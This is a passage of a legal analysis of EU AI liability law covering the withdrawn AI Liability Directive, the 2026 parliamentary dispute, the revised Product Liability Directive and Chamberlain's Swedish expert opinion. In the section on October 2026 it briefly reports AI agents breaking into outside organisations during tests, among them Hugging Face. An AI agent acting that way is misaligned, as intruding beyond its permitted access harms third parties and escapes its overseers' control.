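Li and Schütte call the proposal a "liability framework in the name only". Fault, damage and causation would have kept their different national meanings, and even the directive's scope would have varied between countries. In France, for example, a person who has a contract with the defendant generally cannot sue in tort, so customers could not have used the directive against their own provider. German law lets the injured person choose between contract and tort.

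The Commission argued that Member States would find a modest directive easier to accept. Private law rests on long national traditions, and governments are reluctant to change it. One of the three options the Commission compared combined easier proof with strict liability and compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. In the public consultation, which drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academics strongly supported that combination, but most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate. The Commission decided to ease the burden of proof first and review the need for strict liability five years after the deadline for national legislation. Member States would have had two years to legislate, so the review would have come about seven years after the directive entered into force.

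Li and Schütte accept part of this reasoning. They doubt that Member States could agree on where strict liability should apply, and note that differences between national laws do not by themselves justify harmonisation. The modest approach also made legal sense, because access to records helps a claimant however national law defines fault. But the political prediction was wrong, as national governments did not agree even to this version.

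### How the proposal fell

The Parliament suspended its work on the directive until the AI Act was adopted. A study requested by its Legal Affairs Committee then recommended a wider scope in September 2024. On 11 February 2025 the Commission put the proposal on its list of planned withdrawals, giving the reason as "no foreseeable agreement" (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). It added that it would consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

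The announcement followed a summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP in charge of the proposal, warned of a "Wild West" in AI liability, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. But in the internal market committee, his own political group joined the Renew and Patriots groups in rejecting the proposal. Stieffatre reports in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Voss continued to defend it before the formal withdrawal. He argued that the EU had 27 different liability laws and that combining them would not burden companies, though he was prepared to drop the proposal if it brought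 no added value.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, used the same problem to argue for withdrawal, telling Euronews (2025) that Member States would have applied the directive in different ways. This was probably true, since a directive needs national legislation and this one left the main concepts to national law. However, it is a better argument for a regulation, which applies directly, than for withdrawal. Withdrawing the directive left all 27 national laws in place with no shared minimum rules on evidence.

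The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it on 6 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). The Parliament could have challenged the decision in court, but its Legal Affairs Committee voted against this on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. National tort law therefore still governs fault-based claims over AI. The accountant can still argue that a breach of the AI Act shows carelessness, but without the directive's right to disclosure or its presumption of causation. Chamberlain does not appear to have commented publicly on the withdrawal or answered Sweden's 2022–2023 consultation on the two proposals.

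### The dispute in October 2026

The question came up again after AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) connects these incidents with the new calls for liability rules and reports that Virkkunen considers the AI Act enough to deal with autonomous agents.

The Parliament debated the matter on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The split did not completely follow party lines, because Voss, from Kokalari's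 political family, included liability requirements in his proposal for an international inspection regime.

*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the directive's withdrawal. He said the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents the national governments. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. The Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, had argued in an interview that fines under the Act may punish a company without compensating anyone it harmed. His objection is sound, and the product liability rules answer it only in part, because they apply only when a product is defective.

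Bringing back the 2022 text would do little about the incidents that revived the debate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they were not doing a typical high-risk task, such as screening job applicants or controlling a medical device. Unless a court classed the system as high-risk, Hugging Face could not have used Article 3 to obtain OpenAI's records. It would also have had to identify a duty of care that OpenAI had breached during the test. Meeting Van Sparrentak's demand would therefore require a new law. In late October the Commission was still defending its decision to withdraw the 2022 text.

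## What does the revised Product Liability Directive change, and what does Chamberlain say of it?

The revised Product Liability Directive became law, unlike the Parliament's draft regulation and the AI Liability Directive. The European Parliament and Council adopted *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on 23 October 2024 to replace a directive from 1985. Both versions make manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new version extends this liability to software and makes claims easier to prove. Member States have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law and, with few exceptions, may not give victims more or less protection than it provides.

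The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while the old directive still covers earlier ones. The original wording, which appears in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, was "after 9 December 2026", so neither directive would have covered a product released on 9 December. A correction published on 7 May 2026 fixed this.

### Software and the companies behind it

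The revised directive counts software as a product, whether it runs inside a machine or on its own. According to the legal information service DataGuidance, Recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, so a provider under the AI Act will usually be the manufacturer under the directive. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own commercial product is still liable if the software makes the product defective.

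An injured person can sue the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of a defective component, such as the AI software inside it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable. If neither exists, the company that stores and ships the product is liable instead. When nobody in the EU can be identified, a distributor has one month to name a liable company or its own supplier, or it becomes liable itself. The same applies to some online marketplaces. No contract or national law may limit what these companies owe the victim, so the directive has no equivalent of the €2 million cap in the Parliament's draft.

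### What makes software defective

A product is defective if it is less safe than people may reasonably expect, or than the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the instructions, the needs of the intended users and whether the product can keep learning after release. A manufacturer that keeps control of its product, for example by being able to update it, is responsible for its safety until that control ends. The directive does not state the time at which the product's safety is judged if someone is injured while the manufacturer still has control. Regeringen's *En ny produktansvarslag* (2026), the Swedish government's draft act of 13 August, uses the time of the injury.

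A product is not defective just because a better version comes out later. This matters for AI developers, who release improved models every few months. Without this rule, each release would be evidence that their older models were defective.

An AI system can comply with the AI Act and still be defective, because safety requirements are only one of the circumstances a court considers when deciding whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. Manufacturers have a defence if their product is defective *because* it complies with the law, but this will rarely help an AI developer. The AI Act sets no figure for accuracy, so a developer could hardly claim that the Act forced it to sell an inaccurate system.

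### An overdose on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital uses a pump that gives patients morphine after surgery, with AI software that monitors their breathing and adjusts the dose. An American company makes the pump, a Finnish company wrote the software, and a German importer brought this pump model onto the EU market in March 2027. In September the American company sends out an update with a faulty version of the software. That night the pump gives a patient several times the dose she needs, a nurse overlooks the alarm, and the patient suffers brain damage.

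The patient can claim the whole sum from any of the three companies if the software was defective. The nurse's mistake does not reduce what the companies owe the patient, although national law may let them recover part of that sum from the hospital.

She will need technical records to prove the defect. Under Article 9, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it holds once she has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The limits on disclosure are much the same as in the withdrawn directive, but Article 9 covers every kind of product, not only high-risk AI. The court can also require the defendant to present the material in an understandable form, so she may not have to interpret raw software logs.

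Article 10 then gives her four ways to have the court presume a defect.

| Ground for presuming a defect | What it would take in her case |
|---|---|
| Failure to disclose | The company withholds relevant evidence that it has to disclose |
| Breach of safety law | She shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury |
| Obvious malfunction | She shows that an obvious malfunction injured her during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances |
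| Excessive difficulty | Despite disclosure, the technology makes proof excessively difficult, and she shows that a defect is likely |

The last ground is probably the most useful in AI cases, because an expert may be unable to explain the dose even after the company has handed over everything it has. This ground can also support a presumption of causation. Otherwise, the court presumes causation once the defect is established and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, as breathing failure is typical of a morphine overdose.

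The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by proving that the patient reacted to another drug. It cannot avoid liability by showing that the pump was safe in March, because the defect came from an update under its control. It could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available (the development risk defence). Since the company still controlled the software, knowledge gained between March and September should count too.

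### The postponed AI Act duties

A breach of the AI Act could be the second ground in the table. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk safety component. Suppose the pump's software is also high-risk, and its developer trained it only on data from healthy young adults. If that breached the Act's data-quality duty, the patient could argue that the duty is meant to prevent dosing errors in people like her. If the court agreed, it would presume a defect.

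She could not use this argument in 2027, because the data-quality duty will not yet apply to the pump. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *Updates to the AI Act and Product Liability Directive*, by the Nordic law firm Hannes Snellman, gives the old and new dates.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Time after the new liability rules start |
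|---|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Almost 20 months |
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Almost 12 months |

Under the original timetable, the Annex III duties would have applied before the liability rules, and the gap for medical devices would have been about eight months.

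The patient does not lose her claim. The EU's medical devices regulation already imposes mandatory safety requirements, and a breach of those can lead to the same presumption. She can also use the other three grounds, or try to persuade the court that people are entitled to expect dosing software to meet standards the EU published in 2024, even if they do not bind the developer yet. The delay is a bigger problem for claimants where AI can injure people but no other detailed safety law applies. That may be true of software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, if it does not qualify as a medical device.

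For some products the gap will last long after the high-risk duties start. Under Article 111 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, systems already on the market by then are subject to those duties only if their design later changes significantly. If the pump's design stays much the same, a patient it injures in 2030 may still be unable to rely on those duties.

Chamberlain remarked in 2022 that neither of the two liability proposals focused primarily on risk categories. This describes the revised Product Liability Directive better than the withdrawn proposal, since disclosure and the presumptions are available for systems in every risk category. The categories still matter indirectly. The AI Act's detailed safety requirements apply only to high-risk systems, so a claimant harmed by another kind of system can't rely on a breach of them.

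### What the directive leaves out

The hospital is a deployer, and deployers are generally not liable under the directive, so the patient would have to sue it under national law over the missed alarm. In Sweden she might not have to sue anyone, because healthcare providers must carry patient insurance that covers injuries from faulty medical equipment without proof of carelessness. Few people harmed by AI outside healthcare have similar cover.

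However, a deployer becomes a manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use, or substantially modifies someone else's and then puts it into service. A hospital that retrained the pump's software to treat children, which the manufacturer had not foreseen, might be liable for any resulting harm if the change increased the risk.

The directive also limits the kinds of damage that count:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
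- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

Victims can recover the financial losses that follow from such damage, and compensation for pain and suffering as far as national law allows. The accountant rejected by a biased recruitment tool has suffered none of the three types of damage, because discrimination is not one of them and her lost salary does not follow from an injury. If the rejection led to diagnosed depression, she would have a recognised type of damage, but she would still have to show that the tool was unsafe and not merely unfair, and that it caused her illness. A person whose political views an algorithm has guessed has no product liability claim either, though the directive leaves rights under the GDPR untouched. The directive therefore does not cover most of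 the immaterial harm that Chamberlain expected to become common.

Only natural persons can claim, so the directive would give a company such as Hugging Face nothing after a break-in by AI agents.

### Chamberlain's opinion for Uppsala University

Chamberlain assessed the directive in *Remiss av Betänkandet En ny produktansvarslag* (2025), an expert opinion she wrote for Uppsala University, dated 16 December 2025. The Swedish Ministry of Justice had asked for comments on *En ny produktansvarslag* (2025), a proposal for a new product liability act from the government inquiry Produktansvarsutredningen. The opinion supports the proposal without major objections.

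Her main reason is that the new act would follow the directive's text more closely than Sweden's act of 1992 does, which would make the law more harmonised and predictable for consumers. She gives the example of the three-year time limit, which under the 1992 act runs from when the victim knew or should have known that a claim was possible. She fears that courts may apply this vague wording inconsistently or harshly. The new act lists what the victim must know about: the damage, the defect and who may be liable. She also considers the presumptions justified, and reports the Commission's finding that victims most often fail because they can't prove a defect and its link to their injury.

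Chamberlain does not regard the easier proof requirements as a big change for Sweden. In her view, Swedish courts have already established a general principle that lightens the burden of proof where causation is hard to investigate.

Chamberlain says little about AI in the opinion. She gives an AI computer program as an example of the stand-alone software that the act would newly cover. Later she writes that the directive fills a gap left by the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. She considers it important that the product liability rules now cover causation, transparency and disclosure "at least partly", and says it remains to be seen whether they need further development. The qualification is necessary because the withdrawn directive would also have helped people suing deployers, and companies suing anyone. de Boiscuillé (2026) is less satisfied with the reform. In *New product liability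 in the Age of AI*, he finds that it brings AI within product liability law but is only partly adapted to the problems of proof, and he describes it as an updated version of an old regime.

Her clearest reservation is about time limits for injuries that appear late. The directive extends the final deadline for these from 10 to 25 years, which she finds reasonable. But she thinks the inquiry should have compared the rules with Sweden's general law on limitation, under which the ten-year period usually starts with the harmful act, so a claim can expire before the victim falls ill. She also mentions *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-338/24), a case then before the CJEU, about when the time limit starts to run for a victim whose disease gradually gets worse. She sees difficult questions about the right to an effective remedy and access to a court if such claims can expire.

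Her concern applies to AI programs that are updated after launch, a case she does not discuss. The ten-year deadline runs from the day the product first reached the market, and only a substantial modification restarts it. If a company launches an AI program in 2027 and a faulty update injures someone in 2038, the deadline has already passed, unless the update was a substantial modification or the injury was one that appears late.

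Chamberlain also supports keeping the development risk defence. She argues that most unforeseeable injuries come from medicines, and Sweden has had a separate insurance scheme for those injuries since 1978. She has seen no sign of victims going without compensation. Her argument is good for medicines but weak for AI, because the scheme does not cover software and past experience dates from when Sweden's product liability act did not cover stand-alone programs. A Member State can introduce an exception to the defence only for specific categories of products and only if the public interest justifies it. Within those limits, Sweden could have considered an exception for self-learning medical software.

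Her support is consistent with her 2022 description of strict liability for high-risk AI as "quite radical", because the two forms of liability differ. The Parliament's draft would have made the operator pay for harm from a listed system even if the system had worked properly. Under the directive, the manufacturer pays only if the product was defective, a principle Swedish law has applied to physical products for decades.

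### The insurers' objection

Sweden's insurance association, Svensk Försäkring, was much more worried about the 2022 proposal. In *Förslag till nytt direktiv om produktansvar och direktiv om skadeståndsansvar* (2023), it warned the Ministry of Justice that the directive could make risk harder to price. Swedish liability insurance normally covers everything a company owes under the EU's product liability rules, and the association saw a clear risk that insurers would start to cover less or charge high premiums. It was most worried about lost data, because one faulty update can destroy files belonging to a very large number of users at once, and an insurer has little basis for estimating the total loss.

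The association also objected that the proposal's rules on evidence eased the burden of proof for every product and every type of damage. It accepted that Swedish courts had eased the burden in some situations, such as complex causation. Chamberlain, however, sees a general principle in the same case law. If she is right, insurers already bear much of this risk, and the directive mainly codifies what Swedish courts do now. Neither text analyses enough judgments to settle which reading is right.

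The European Parliament and Council met some of the association's demands. Disclosure under the directive begins only once a case is in court, and the defendant can also request evidence from the claimant. But the final text keeps the presumption of causation for typical damage, which the insurers opposed, and allows 25 years for claims over injuries that appear late, although the insurers thought even 15 years too long.

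By November 2025 Svensk Försäkring's criticism had narrowed. In *En ny produktansvarslag* (2025), its response to the Swedish inquiry, the association asked how far a court may combine the presumptions of defect and causation. Chamberlain notes that both can arise in the same dispute, and the directive expressly allows a court to presume both when proof is excessively difficult. The question is harder when a company withholds its records. The court then presumes a defect without knowing what it is, so it can't easily decide whether the injury is typical of that defect. The August draft of the Swedish act does not resolve this problem.

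The effect on insurance premiums remains uncertain. Chamberlain reports the inquiry's view that insurance costs may rise, but that keeping the development risk defence should limit the increase. Regelrådet is the Swedish body that checks impact assessments for effects on companies. A day after Chamberlain's response, its *Yttrande över En ny produktansvarslag* concluded that the inquiry's assessment did not meet the legal requirements. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by 9 December 2030.

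### Sweden's late start

The government's August draft would have started the new act on 9 December 2026, in time for the EU deadline. Regeringen's bill *En ny produktansvarslag* (2026) followed on 15 October. By the time the parliamentary committee on civil affairs backed the bill on 19 November, the proposed start had moved to 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Parliament scheduled its vote for 25 November, but even if the bill passed, Sweden would miss the deadline by just over three weeks.

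The delay could affect some products for years. Under the August draft, the 1992 act would still apply to products released before the new act takes effect. If the final act keeps that rule, someone injured in 2029 by an AI program released on 15 December 2026 could not rely on the new Swedish act, although the directive covers the program. An individual generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so the victim might have to seek compensation from the Swedish state for implementing the directive late.
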